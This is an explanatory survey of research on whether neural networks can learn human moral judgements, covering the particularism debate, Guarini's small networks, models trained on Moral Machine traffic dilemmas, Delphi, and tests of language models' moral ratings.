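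This reply makes learning look harder, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to learn. Suppose people who share an outlook read descriptions of new cases and agree in their judgements. Their outlook is the same for every case, so any difference in their verdicts from one case to another must come from a difference in the descriptions. The verdicts are therefore a function of the descriptions, and the approximation theorems imply that some network can match this function. An outsider may still have no reason to group the cases as insiders do, and so may need far more examples to find the function.

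The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of the shapelessness claim. The weaker version is that the meaning of a moral word includes no non-moral pattern, though someone who studied the acts the word applies to might still discover one. The stronger version is that no such pattern exists. Only the stronger version implies that a network will fail, and the encyclopedia notes that analysing concepts alone is unlikely to settle whether the stronger version is true. McDowell, as Tsu reads him, claims only that there need not be a pattern.

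Tsu also offers "jade" as an example of a word used consistently for things without a common feature. It refers to both jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. Tsu dismisses "either jadeite or nephrite" as a trivial pattern that nobody would bother to deny. Yet a program trained on the chemistry of a few hundred labelled stones could easily learn it and would classify new stones correctly. A pattern that is trivial to a philosopher looking for principles may therefore be enough for a network.

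Tsu also objects that "similar acts deserve similar verdicts" means little until someone specifies how to measure similarity. Jadeite and nephrite are alike by some measures and quite different by others. Jackson, Pettit and Smith don't supply a measure, but a network produces one during training, and researchers can examine it.

### Guarini's networks

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without moral principles. Guarini tested this with the small network described earlier, which classified cases of killing and allowing to die. The cases drew on six motives and eight consequences. Each phrase had its own numerical code. The network had eight input units to receive the codes, 24 hidden units between input and output, and one output unit.

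The network was a simple recurrent one. After each phrase, it copied the values of its hidden units to 24 further units, which fed them back in with the next phrase, so that earlier phrases could affect how it processed later ones. Guarini compared two ways of training such networks. One supplied the target verdict only after the whole case had been entered, while the other trained the network to classify the case as it came in. The second method was always faster, and it worked for some networks that could not learn at all with the first.

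Many of the cases resembled a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up attached to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini labelled it permissible to escape an imposed burden by allowing another person to die, but not by killing them. The network condemned all the new killings of this type. It also classed all 33 new cases of allowing someone to die as permissible, again after only four training cases. Both types of case involved the burden, so the network could not have told them apart by the burden alone.

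To test the features separately, Guarini gave the network fragments of cases. It classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible. When Guarini replaced the verb with a code the network had never seen, leaving only the information that Jill escapes a burden, it classified the case as permissible. Killing thus seemed to push the output towards impermissible and escape from a burden towards permissible, with killing outweighing escape when both were present. The first result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the network had been trained to classify cases before they were complete.

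After a complete case, the values of the network's 24 hidden units locate that case as a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these points differed most. The main direction separated permissible from impermissible cases. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people moved a case towards one end, while self-defence, escape from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the other. Nobody had labelled which cases were similar, so the network had arrived at this arrangement by learning the verdicts.

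In the hidden units, a case of killing to escape a burden was unexpectedly closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network's output for it was "impermissible". According to Guarini, each feature pushes in the same direction throughout the network but with different strength at different stages. Escape from the burden outweighs killing in the hidden units, but killing outweighs escape at the output. Adding either feature shifts cases in a regular way, which would be hard to explain if the network treated "killing to escape a burden" as an indivisible whole.

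Guarini describes this network's behaviour in terms of contributory standards, which specify that a feature counts for or against an act but leave open whether other features outweigh it. A contributory standard against killing can therefore allow killing in self-defence, which an exceptionless rule would condemn. Guarini concludes that particularists are right that the force of a reason depends on its context, but that they underrate these more modest principles. If features did not usually count in the same direction, a learner would have to store each case separately and would have nothing to apply to a new one.

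Dancy can accept part of this, because his view allows a feature to count for or against an act by default, though the context may cancel or reverse its effect. Guarini tests that idea with a person stuck in the only exit from a cave, trapping many others inside. In one version the others must kill this person to escape, in another they must wound him gravely, and in a third they need only ask him to make an effort. Suppose we think all three acts are permissible. If saving the group cancelled the moral weight of killing, the first case should be as innocent as the third, yet it seems much more like the second. Killing therefore still counts against the act even when other considerations outweigh it. A questionnaire that offers only the answers "permissible" and "not permissible" could miss this difference, since a respondent might choose "permissible" all three times.

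The experiment is limited evidence about people. Guarini calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that another way of measuring distance could give different results. More importantly, the labels were Guarini's own. If the person labelling the cases thinks killing always counts against an act, a network that learns the labels will probably come to treat killing that way too. The experiment shows that a learner can generalise using contributory standards that nobody programmed into it, but not that the judgements of many different people would have the same structure.

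### Standards too long to state

Contributory standards can become long and complicated, because each may need conditions for other features that strengthen, weaken or cancel the one it mentions. In Guarini's example, planning a bank robbery in detail, including how to kill the tellers, makes the killing worse. But planning how to kill invading soldiers within the laws of war may make that killing less bad, because it keeps the violence under control.

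*Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (Guarini, 2010) calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for someone to use as a premise when working out what to do. Even if the list of things that make killing better or worse is too long to survey, the list of things that stop it from counting against an act may be short. We could then still use the standard that killing counts against an act, by an amount that varies, except in those few circumstances. If the second list is also too long, no usable standard is left.

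A trained network's weights fix an output for every possible input, so it computes a definite function that could be written as a formula. For the traffic-dilemma network of Agrawal and colleagues, the formula would contain more than three thousand numbers. It would be finite and give a verdict in every case, but nobody could reason with it, so it would not be a standard by Guarini's criterion. However, researchers can sometimes recover much simpler principles from a large network.

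The existence of such a function therefore doesn't settle the dispute between generalists and particularists. Guarini describes a possible middle position, in which mathematical analysis of a network shows that certain features have strong general tendencies that any learner would need to master the cases, but the exceptions are too numerous to list in words. Learning would then depend on something general, as generalists claim, even though particularists would be right that nobody can state it as a usable principle. Guarini does not claim that human morality is like this, and sees no reason to think that the small network is.

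### What each side should expect

A network's results are relevant to the dispute only if its inputs describe cases in non-moral terms. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* points out that if "murder" means wrongful killing, even a particularist can agree that murder is always wrong. A network given the word "murder" has likewise been given part of the answer. Some of Guarini's phrases come close to this, since calling people "innocent" or a burden "imposed" already suggests who is in the right.

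Removing all such words creates a different problem. Guarini compares a rape with an enslavement. Non-moral descriptions of the two acts may share no phrase, but someone with the concept of autonomy sees that both take away a person's control over their own life. The network had no way to work this out. A fair test therefore needs non-moral descriptions detailed enough for people to recognise what matters in them. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that any general description could be complete, because our duties to a friend or relative can depend on the unique history of that relationship. But people who judge a stranger's case from a written summary don't know that history either, so the missing history can't explain why a network given the same summary does worse than they do.

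A generalist who believes in a few short principles should expect a network to learn quickly from such descriptions and a short formula to predict nearly as well as the network. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue only that there is a pattern a learner can find. That pattern may be extremely complex, so a network might need very many examples, and there might be no short formula that predicts as well.

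Dancy has suggested that networks could learn right from wrong without principles, so he need not expect them to fail. If features have default moral effects that context can reverse, a network should do well on ordinary combinations of features and make most of its errors on cases with reversals missing from its training data. Adding cases with those reversals should reduce the errors. High accuracy would be consistent with Dancy's view as long as the function the network learned was too long to state.

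McDowell's view gives more reason to expect trouble, and Graff applies it to machines that learn from examples. Graff argues that such a system, lacking a human form of life, may generalise in ways that people would find wrong, though it might still be reliable in restricted areas of public morality. This suggests that a network could score well on held-out cases resembling its training set but badly on a new kind of case about which people still agree, and that training on more examples of the old kinds would not fix this. Researchers could test for this by leaving one type of dilemma out of training and comparing the network's accuracy on it with the highest accuracy that people's level of agreement allows. A low score would fit McDowell's view, but it could also have more ordinary causes, such as a feature that never varied in the training cases.

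## Networks trained on coded traffic dilemmas

In 2018, a year after Pijkeren's thesis, researchers published players' answers from the Moral Machine, an online game about unavoidable crashes. Networks trained on millions of these answers have predicted people's choices in new dilemmas with accuracy fairly close to the maximum that disagreement between people allows, and simple formulas have done almost as well.

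### The Moral Machine survey

The Moral Machine opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a car will kill one of two groups, and respondents answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" Each group has one to five characters from twenty types, including a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

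Each session has 13 dilemmas, one of which is completely random. The other 12 are drawn from about 26 million possibilities and include two for each of six contrasts: men versus women, young versus old, fit versus overweight, high versus low status, humans versus pets, and more versus fewer lives. The game also varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

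The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones.

*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* reports the first large test of a network on these data. The test used only dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, which left 12,478,340 decisions. Forty-two numbers describe each dilemma: twenty for the characters on the left, twenty for those on the right, one for the side the car is heading towards, and one for the crossing signal. If a pregnant woman is on the left and a cat is on the right, two of the forty character inputs are 1 and the other 38 are 0. The signal needs only one number because, when there is a signal, one group is crossing legally and the other illegally.

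### A choice model and a worked dilemma

The researchers compared the network with four choice models, simple formulas that add up weighted features of each option and turn the difference into a probability. The value of saving a group is

*v* = Σ *u*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + Σ *λ*ₘ*f*ₘ

Here *u*ᵢ is the weight of character type *i*, and *l*ᵢ is 1 if that type is in the group and 0 if not. The second sum covers moral principles: *f*ₘ is 1 if principle *m* applies to the group, and *λ*ₘ is the weight of that principle. If *L* and *R* are the values of the left and right groups, the predicted probability that a player saves the left group is

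P(left) = e^*L* / (e^*L* + e^*R*)

This equals 1/(1 + e^(−(*L* − *R*))), the formula used in the simplest kind of network. The choice models are therefore networks without hidden layers, and the comparison tests what the hidden layers add.

Suppose a car is heading towards a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally on the left, while a cat is crossing legally on the right. To save the woman, the car must swerve. Take a weight of 1.0 for the woman, 0.1 for the cat, −0.95 for crossing illegally and −0.3 for requiring the car to swerve. These weights are invented, but they give almost the same prediction as the fitted model. The woman's side has a value of 1.0 − 0.95 − 0.3 = −0.25, and the cat's side has a value of 0.1. The predicted probability of saving the woman is e^(−0.25) / (e^(−0.25) + e^(0.1)), or 41%.

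In the choice between a woman and a cat, 77.9% of players saved the woman, and the network predicted 79.7%. The choice model went wrong because it applies the same penalties for swerving and illegal crossing in every dilemma. Those penalties may suit a choice between two people, but here they together outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat.

### The accuracy of the five models

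The researchers trained every model on 80% of the decisions and tested it on the other 20%. Their network had three hidden layers of 32 units each.

| Model | What it can take into account | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Weight | Characters, all with the same weight | 57.1% |
| Animals vs. People | One weight for humans and one for animals | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | A separate weight for each character type | 73.2% |
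| Expanded | The same, plus swerving and illegal crossing | 76.3% |
| Neural network | Any combination of the 42 inputs | 77.4% |

Most of the improvement over random guessing came from giving each character type its own weight. The network's accuracy was only 1.1 percentage points higher than the best choice model's, but on a test set of about 2.5 million decisions that is roughly 27,000 more correct predictions, which is too many to be luck.

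Accuracy also understates the network's advantage, because it ignores how close each prediction is to the true share. In some dilemmas, the two models' predictions were far apart. When the car was heading towards a boy crossing illegally and the alternative was to hit an old man crossing legally, 35.0% of players saved the old man. The network predicted 34.1% and the choice model 64.7%.

### The measured learning curve

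This ranking depends on a very large dataset. The researchers retrained the models on samples of different sizes, using five random splits into training and test data. On samples the size of a large laboratory experiment, the choice models did very well and the network did worse. The choice models improved little as the samples grew. The network kept improving until it levelled off above about 100,000 decisions, and it overtook the choice models only at that scale.

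This is consistent with the number of weights each model has to learn. The Expanded model has 22, one for each character type and one for each of the two principles, while the network has about 3,500.

With 10,000 decisions, the network predicted moral choices worse than a simple choice model, but with more answers from the same players to the same kind of dilemma, it predicted them better. A researcher who had only the smaller dataset might have blamed the complexity of human ethics for the network's poor predictions. If each of Pijkeren's forty-two training instances was a single answer, this network needed more than two thousand times as many answers to outperform the choice model, though a smaller network might have needed fewer.

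### How much a few principles explain

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers looked for dilemmas that it predicted much better than the Expanded model did and sorted them into groups by hand. One group set humans against animals, as in the case of the pregnant woman and the cat. In another, the two sides differed mainly in age. Both contrasts are among the six that the Moral Machine's designers built into the game without telling the players.

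The researchers therefore added all six contrasts to the choice model as new principles. In the worked example, a bonus of 1.6 for being the human side in a humans-versus-animals dilemma raises the woman's value from −0.25 to 1.35 and the prediction from 41% to 78%, almost exactly the observed share. In practice, adding a principle means refitting all the weights. With the six additions, the choice model's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.1%, closing most of the gap to the network's 77.4%.

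Giving the network the six contrasts as extra inputs helped when data were scarce but made no difference when data were plentiful. This suggests that the network had learned the contrasts from the 42 numbers, but needed many examples to do so.

The result supports the generalist expectation that a short formula should predict nearly as well as a network. But it holds for a narrow class of cases, and the new principles had exceptions. Players strongly favoured humans over animals, but much less so when all the humans were criminals. Swerving mattered more in some contrasts than in others. The force of these features depends on context, as particularists would expect, but a formula can include such effects once someone has noticed them.

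### Checking a simple model against the network

In a follow-up study, Agrawal and colleagues turned this procedure into a general method, which they call scientific regret minimisation. The usual way to improve a model is to look at the cases where its predictions differ most from the data. In a huge dataset, many of the largest differences are noise. If *f* is the true share of people who make a choice, *g* is the simple model's prediction, and the observed share is *f* plus random noise with variance σ², then the average squared difference between data and model is

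E[(*f* − *g*)²] + σ²

Only the first term measures the model's mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues instead compared the simple model with a trained network. This removes σ² but adds the network's own errors, so it helps only if the network is accurate enough. They treated the point where the network began to outperform the choice model as a rough sign that it was.

In one dilemma, a car is heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 players killed the humans. The choice model predicted 11.5% and the network predicted 16.8%. Both predictions are within the range for 44 similar dilemmas, in which 11.3% to 25.5% of players killed the humans. The 99.4% figure is much too far from these to be sampling error among 649 independent answers, so something may have gone wrong in collecting them. A researcher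 who tried to make the choice model fit this result would have made the model worse.

The follow-up used 15,226,477 decisions and tested its models only on dilemmas that had not appeared in training. The first study doesn't report doing this, so some of its test dilemmas may also have been in its training data. Under the stricter test, the network was 76.8% accurate, compared with 75.6% for a choice model with character weights and the same two principles as before. The network's probabilities were also close to the observed shares on average, so it could predict both the majority's choice and how people would split. A line fitted to the observed shares and the network's predictions had a slope of 1.003 and an intercept of 0.001, where perfect calibration would give 1 and 0.

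Agrawal and colleagues estimated the ceiling at 80.4% using a lookup table of the observed shares. The true ceiling is probably lower, because they tested the table on the same answers they used to build it. The network improved on a coin toss by 26.8 percentage points out of a possible 30.4, a completeness of at least 88%.

The six contrasts explained less of the gap this time, raising the choice model only from 75.6% to 76.0%. Agrawal and colleagues then added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other humans, and combinations of contrasts with the crossing signal and the side the car was on. After four rounds, the choice model matched the network at 76.8%. By then it had about 210 weights, far fewer than the network, and each had a plain meaning, but the model was no longer a short list of principles.

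An automatic search for features did worse than a person looking at the network's successes and naming what they had in common. The search started with 1,562 features, including all combinations of two or three of the original ones, and discarded those that had no clear effect. Its accuracy never exceeded 75.9%. A contrast such as young against old depends on all the characters on both sides at once, so combinations of three features can't express it.

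### Three effects and new experiments

Exploring a dataset this way can turn up patterns that exist only in that dataset. Agrawal and colleagues therefore registered predictions about three effects before testing them on new participants. They recruited 2,086 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks.

The first effect was that people protect criminals less than they protect other humans. Participants chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. In all 18 comparisons, they saved the criminal less often than the other human, by 9 to 24 percentage points.

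The second effect concerned children who cross illegally. The basic choice formula makes the same prediction for a girl against an old woman as it does when an adult woman joins each side, because it adds the same amount to both sides. In the Moral Machine data, however, when the young side was crossing illegally in the car's path, 66% of players saved the girl when she was alone but only 53% did when she was with the woman. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children, who may not know better, but not adults. In the new experiment, three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant. However, their published table shows more participants saving the young side when an adult was present, which is the reverse of the effect. The column headings may be swapped, since the text reports the predicted direction, but the discrepancy makes this the least secure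 of the three effects.

The third effect appeared when there was no crossing signal. Players treated a woman in the car's path roughly as if her crossing were midway between legal and illegal, but treated a man almost as if he were crossing illegally. The same happened with athletes and overweight people. In the new experiment, 14% of participants saved a man in the car's path when there was no signal, compared with an average of 25% across the legal and illegal versions. For a woman, the figures were 55% and 50%, and the difference was not significant. All eight registered predictions for this effect held.

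The network was not trained to find any of these effects, and at least two of them reappeared in people whose judgements were not in its training data. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the network had learned something about human judgement.

### A comparison with simulated people

These studies predicted choices without information about the person choosing. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* uses such information and assumes that people's weights for features such as youth or obeying the law follow a normal distribution within a country or culture. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, questioned that assumption because moral values might not cluster so neatly around a group norm.

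Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, examined what happens when the assumption is false. They compared a network with a Bayesian model, which starts from a group's typical values and adjusts them to fit each person's answers. For each simulated participant, a program drew moral weights at random, generated 13 dilemmas, and chose answers with the same kind of formula as the choice models above. They created one population with normally distributed weights, based roughly on estimates for Danish players, and five with increasingly skewed weights but the same averages and correlations. They trained the network on eight answers from each of up to 2,000 simulated people and tested it on 1,000 others.

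The network beat the Bayesian model when the weights were skewed, even though it had no earlier answers from the person it was predicting. The Bayesian model had those answers, as well as the population's true averages and correlations. Training the network further on eight answers from the same person made no significant difference.

These results show that a network can cope with one false assumption that harms a rival model. They can't show that human judgement is learnable, because the researchers put a simple pattern into the data. They also don't show whether real people's values are skewed, which would determine which model works better in practice. Wiedeman and colleagues conclude that a network needs no assumptions about how people turn their values into decisions, but every simulated person compared options by adding up weighted features. A population that reasoned differently might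 have favoured either model.

### Later work on the same data

Later networks have achieved similar accuracy. In *ConjointNet*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used almost the same pedestrian dilemmas and the same 42 inputs as Agrawal and colleagues. Their network was 78.9% accurate, compared with 71.9% for a linear model without hand-made combinations of features. They don't report keeping test dilemmas out of the training set, so training on other people's answers to the same dilemmas may have improved the network's accuracy.

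Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and tested it on 1.7 million dilemmas that were not in its training data. It had about 104,000 weights, some thirty times as many as the network of Agrawal and colleagues, and was 77.1% accurate. The best of the four versions they tried reached 77.5%. The datasets differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with those of Agrawal and colleagues, but there is no sign that a larger network would predict much better from these inputs.

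Simple formulas are also still used. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) describes the moral preferences of each of 137 countries with 24 weights fitted to its players' choices. Other researchers have put similar dilemmas to language models, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026).

### What these dilemmas leave out

In the Moral Machine, the player knows who everyone is and who will die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that both would be uncertain in real driving. They also acknowledge that they did not vary whether the victims were relatives or strangers to the player. The game gives no history in which someone made a promise, caused the danger or acted out of malice, though such facts often decide whether people call an act wrong. A network trained on these choices can't learn how people weigh facts that the game leaves out.

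The designers chose the features, which made the task easier in two ways. Forty-two numbers capture every difference between the pedestrian dilemmas, so the network did not have to learn which details of a situation were relevant. The six contrasts that improved the choice model were also the ones the designers had built the game around. A random sample of real moral problems might not fall into such clear groups.

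Even the strictest of these tests used new combinations of familiar characters. None of the studies left out a whole type of dilemma, such as every case with animals, to see whether the network could predict it from the rest. Research on other human choices suggests that predicting an omitted type would be much harder. Oh and Gobet (*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, 2026) fine-tuned language models of different sizes on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Eight closely comparable models scored almost the same on new participants in familiar experiments, but the spread of their scores was nearly nine times as large on unfamiliar experiments. Transfer to new kinds of moral problem is still possible. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) report that a larger model fine-tuned on the same experiments also captured moral decisions from a study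 outside its training data.

The players were volunteers, and Awad and colleagues warn that they don't represent their countries' populations. Sivill also asks whether people playing a game take the questions seriously. The experiment on criminals and dogs shows how much this could matter. When a criminal was crossing illegally in the car's path, only 37% of Moral Machine players saved him and let the dog die, compared with 63% of the paid participants, who had to pass attention checks. The two groups also saw different sets of dilemmas, so recruitment may not explain the whole difference. Still, a network that perfectly predicted the first group's majority on this dilemma would have been wrong about the second's.

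Players of the game chose what the car should do and were never asked what is fair. Their forty million answers therefore can't show whether a network could predict judgements of fairness, which was the aim stated in Pijkeren's title.

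## Language models tested on written moral scenarios

The forty-two numbers that describe a Moral Machine dilemma leave out promises, motives and past wrongs. A language model's input can include all of these because it is written in ordinary words. Its training text also includes much of what people have written about right and wrong, which gives it an advantage over the traffic networks. But that text may include the test scenarios too, so the model may already have been trained on cases that researchers kept out of fine-tuning.

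### ETHICS and Delphi

Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, an early benchmark (a standard set of test questions), in 2021. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a partly crowdsourced set of "clear cut" scenarios, each labelled ethical or unethical. The labels cover five approaches to morality: justice, deontology (ethics based on duties), virtue ethics, utilitarianism and common sense, so a model trained on ETHICS can learn, for example, to answer as a utilitarian would. People should mostly agree about clear-cut cases, so high scores should be possible, but a good score is little evidence of how a model would do on dilemmas that divide people.

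Delphi learned from a much larger collection of 1.7 million judgements. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday situations, and the rest come from short moral stories, a dataset on social prejudice, and ETHICS itself. According to Talat and colleagues, much of this material originally came from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Jiang and colleagues used the judgements to fine-tune a language model with 11 billion weights. The model had already been trained on common-sense questions, and many moral judgements depend on common-sense knowledge. For example, you have to know what electricity does to see why a child shouldn't touch an electric socket with a coin.

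Delphi was 92.8% accurate on held-out cases, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no special training on these judgements. Part of Delphi's lead probably comes from having learned how the crowdworkers labelled cases. The accuracy of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included thirty labelled examples, too few to teach it much about morality.

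Delphi's accuracy rises quickly with the first training examples and slowly after that. It was 86.9% accurate with 0.1% of the training data, fewer than two thousand examples, and 93.2% accurate on the same test with all of the data. The traffic network, which started from arbitrary weights, needed about 100,000 decisions to outperform a simple formula. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but training on ordinary text seems able to replace a large number of moral examples.

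Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations to test whether Delphi could adjust its judgements to context. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. When added context made people's judgements of a simple act better or worse, Delphi's judgements always changed in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases they also changed by the same amount. So a network can learn much of the dependence on context that particularists emphasise, at least in short everyday examples.

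### Delphi's errors and its critics

Held-out cases from the same collection as the training data don't show how a model handles unusual requests. Visitors soon made such requests after the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in 2021. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, report that Delphi labelled it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. Delphi had extended crowdworkers' reasonable dislike of violence to a sentence that only sounded violent. Visitors also got racist and sexist answers, and a disclaimer appeared on the site within days.

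Jiang and colleagues themselves report other errors. Delphi had trouble with questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, which almost nobody would get wrong. It called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people consider it unclean. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* mentions unlawful acts as another weakness, such as running a red light, which being in a hurry should not excuse but an emergency might.

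To measure prejudice, the researchers combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 descriptions of people, making roughly 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but 6% of those that described people by wealth or class. Most of the errors in that group concerned poor and homeless people. The researchers then collected judgements on questions that Delphi had got wrong in the public demonstration and added them to its training data, which cut the overall rate to 0.7%. So at least some of the errors came from gaps in the training data.

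Talat and colleagues object to the whole project, and some of their objections concern what Delphi's accuracy measures. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "It's bad", which is health advice, and its answers about coffee mix medical advice for pregnant women with a religious rule for Mormons. Short phrases can also be ambiguous. In "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has. Short phrases also leave out context that might change people's judgements. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they faced a dilemma in virtual reality than when they read it as text.

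Other objections would apply even to a perfect predictor. A model like Delphi can at best reproduce the opinions people held when they supplied its data. Talat and colleagues argue that an average of opinions cannot replace ethics, because people work out their ethics through debate and by rejecting norms they used to accept. They add that nobody can hold a program responsible for its verdicts, and they consider such models unsafe however accurate they are.

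In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues defend their decision to include rules of health and manners, citing psychologists who find no coherent boundary between moral and merely conventional norms. They agree that Delphi mainly reflects part of the population of the United States. They also say that it predicts judgements and does not lay down moral truth, and that a system for practical use would need principles to correct the prejudices it learns from people. This is a fair defence of Delphi as a predictor. But if the data include allergies and table manners, 92.8% is a score for a much broader category than moral judgement, and the score on hard moral cases may be lower.

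### A correlation of 0.95

Later studies tested general-purpose models without first training them on moral judgements. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They found that most check whether a model gives the same judgements as people on carefully chosen scenarios. The results depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers choose and how they measure agreement.

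The best-known result comes from Dillion and colleagues, who in 2023 asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to rate 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 30 of these scenarios and four models, and found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

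A program that only sorted acts into good and bad could do just as well on those 30 scenarios. On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), people gave 16 of the acts an average of 2.4 or more and the other 14 an average of about −2 or less. If a program rated every good act +1 and every bad act −1, its ratings would have a correlation of 0.99 with people's averages. The models' scores are therefore evidence that they can tell rescuing a kitten from shaking a baby, but not that they can make finer distinctions. The full set of 464 scenarios included some milder acts, so the correlation of 0.95 on that set may be somewhat better evidence of finer distinctions.

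Correlation also ignores how far apart the ratings are. Suppose people and two models rate five acts on the same scale. All the numbers are invented.

| Act | People's average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking a colleague's stammer | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Jumping a queue | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Taking the last biscuit | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Holding a door open | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Lending a neighbour a ladder | 2 | 3 | 1 |

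Model A's ratings correlate more strongly with people's than Model B's do (0.96 versus 0.80), but Model A's average error is larger (1.4 points versus 0.8). Model A puts the acts in nearly the right order, but its ratings are too extreme. Model B's smaller errors still mix up the order of acts that people rate similarly.

Halving all of Model A's ratings corrects the exaggeration and reduces its average error to 0.3. But no rescaling can separate holding a door from lending a ladder, because Model A gives both the same score. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned should therefore report the correlation, the average error, and the average error after rescaling.

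Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which Matthew Grizzard's team compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 good, bad and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts higher than people did, and bad acts lower. One model used only nine different scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, whereas people's averages took 57 different values.

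### Changing a few words

Schröder and colleagues suspected that the models did well because the scenarios, or sentences very like them, were common in the models' training text. So they changed only a few words in each of their 30 scenarios to give it a different meaning. Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". A campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones.

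The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios. The four models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B (an openly available model from Meta) and Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on human responses. The models received the same instructions as the people, including a warning that strange words in the scenarios were not mistakes, along with some example ratings. Each model answered ten times.

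People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average. The models changed theirs much less, and their correlation with people fell sharply.

| | Average change after rewording | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
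| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

People's ratings of the campaign for prisoners fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 3.86 to 3.81. People's ratings of shaving the elder rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini still rated it −3.82, almost the lowest score possible.

People's average ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated at 0.54, so a program that reproduced the original ratings perfectly and ignored every changed word would score 0.54 on the reworded scenarios (last column). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did no better, and Llama and Centaur did only a little better.

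Disagreement among people can't explain the low scores. Individual ratings varied more for the reworded scenarios, but around 187 people rated each scenario. Averaging their ratings leaves a noise variance of about 0.03, compared with a variance of about 1.6 between the scenarios' average ratings, so a perfect model could still have reached a correlation of about 0.99.

The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur than for the two OpenAI models. Their ratings before and after rewording had correlations of 0.80 and 0.83, which are not significantly different from people's 0.54 after correction for multiple comparisons. A second test did find a difference, with separate lines for people and for each model fitting the change in ratings significantly better than a shared line.

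Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to sentences with similar words, whereas people generalise to situations with similar meanings. The results for some rewordings could have another explanation. "Shave" differs from "shame" by one letter, and a model trained on text with typos might read it as one, despite the warning. This doesn't explain the result for the prisoners example, since "rightfully" is an unlikely typo for "wrongfully". The researchers also wrote the rewordings to expose this weakness, and some are bizarre, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. The test shows that the weakness exists, but not how often it would affect ordinary descriptions of moral problems.

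All four models are also built on language models from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. In a different test, *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares models' decisions on 100 dilemmas with two rounds of human votes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, agreed with the votes on 76% to 79% of the dilemmas, depending on the round and on whether the prompt described the consequences. Adding or removing the consequences changed its decision in 16% of the dilemmas. Without an estimate of the highest agreement possible on these dilemmas, we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement a better model could remove.

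### Centaur

Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Centaur on about ten million responses from 160 psychology experiments. They say it can predict what people will do in any experiment that can be described in words.

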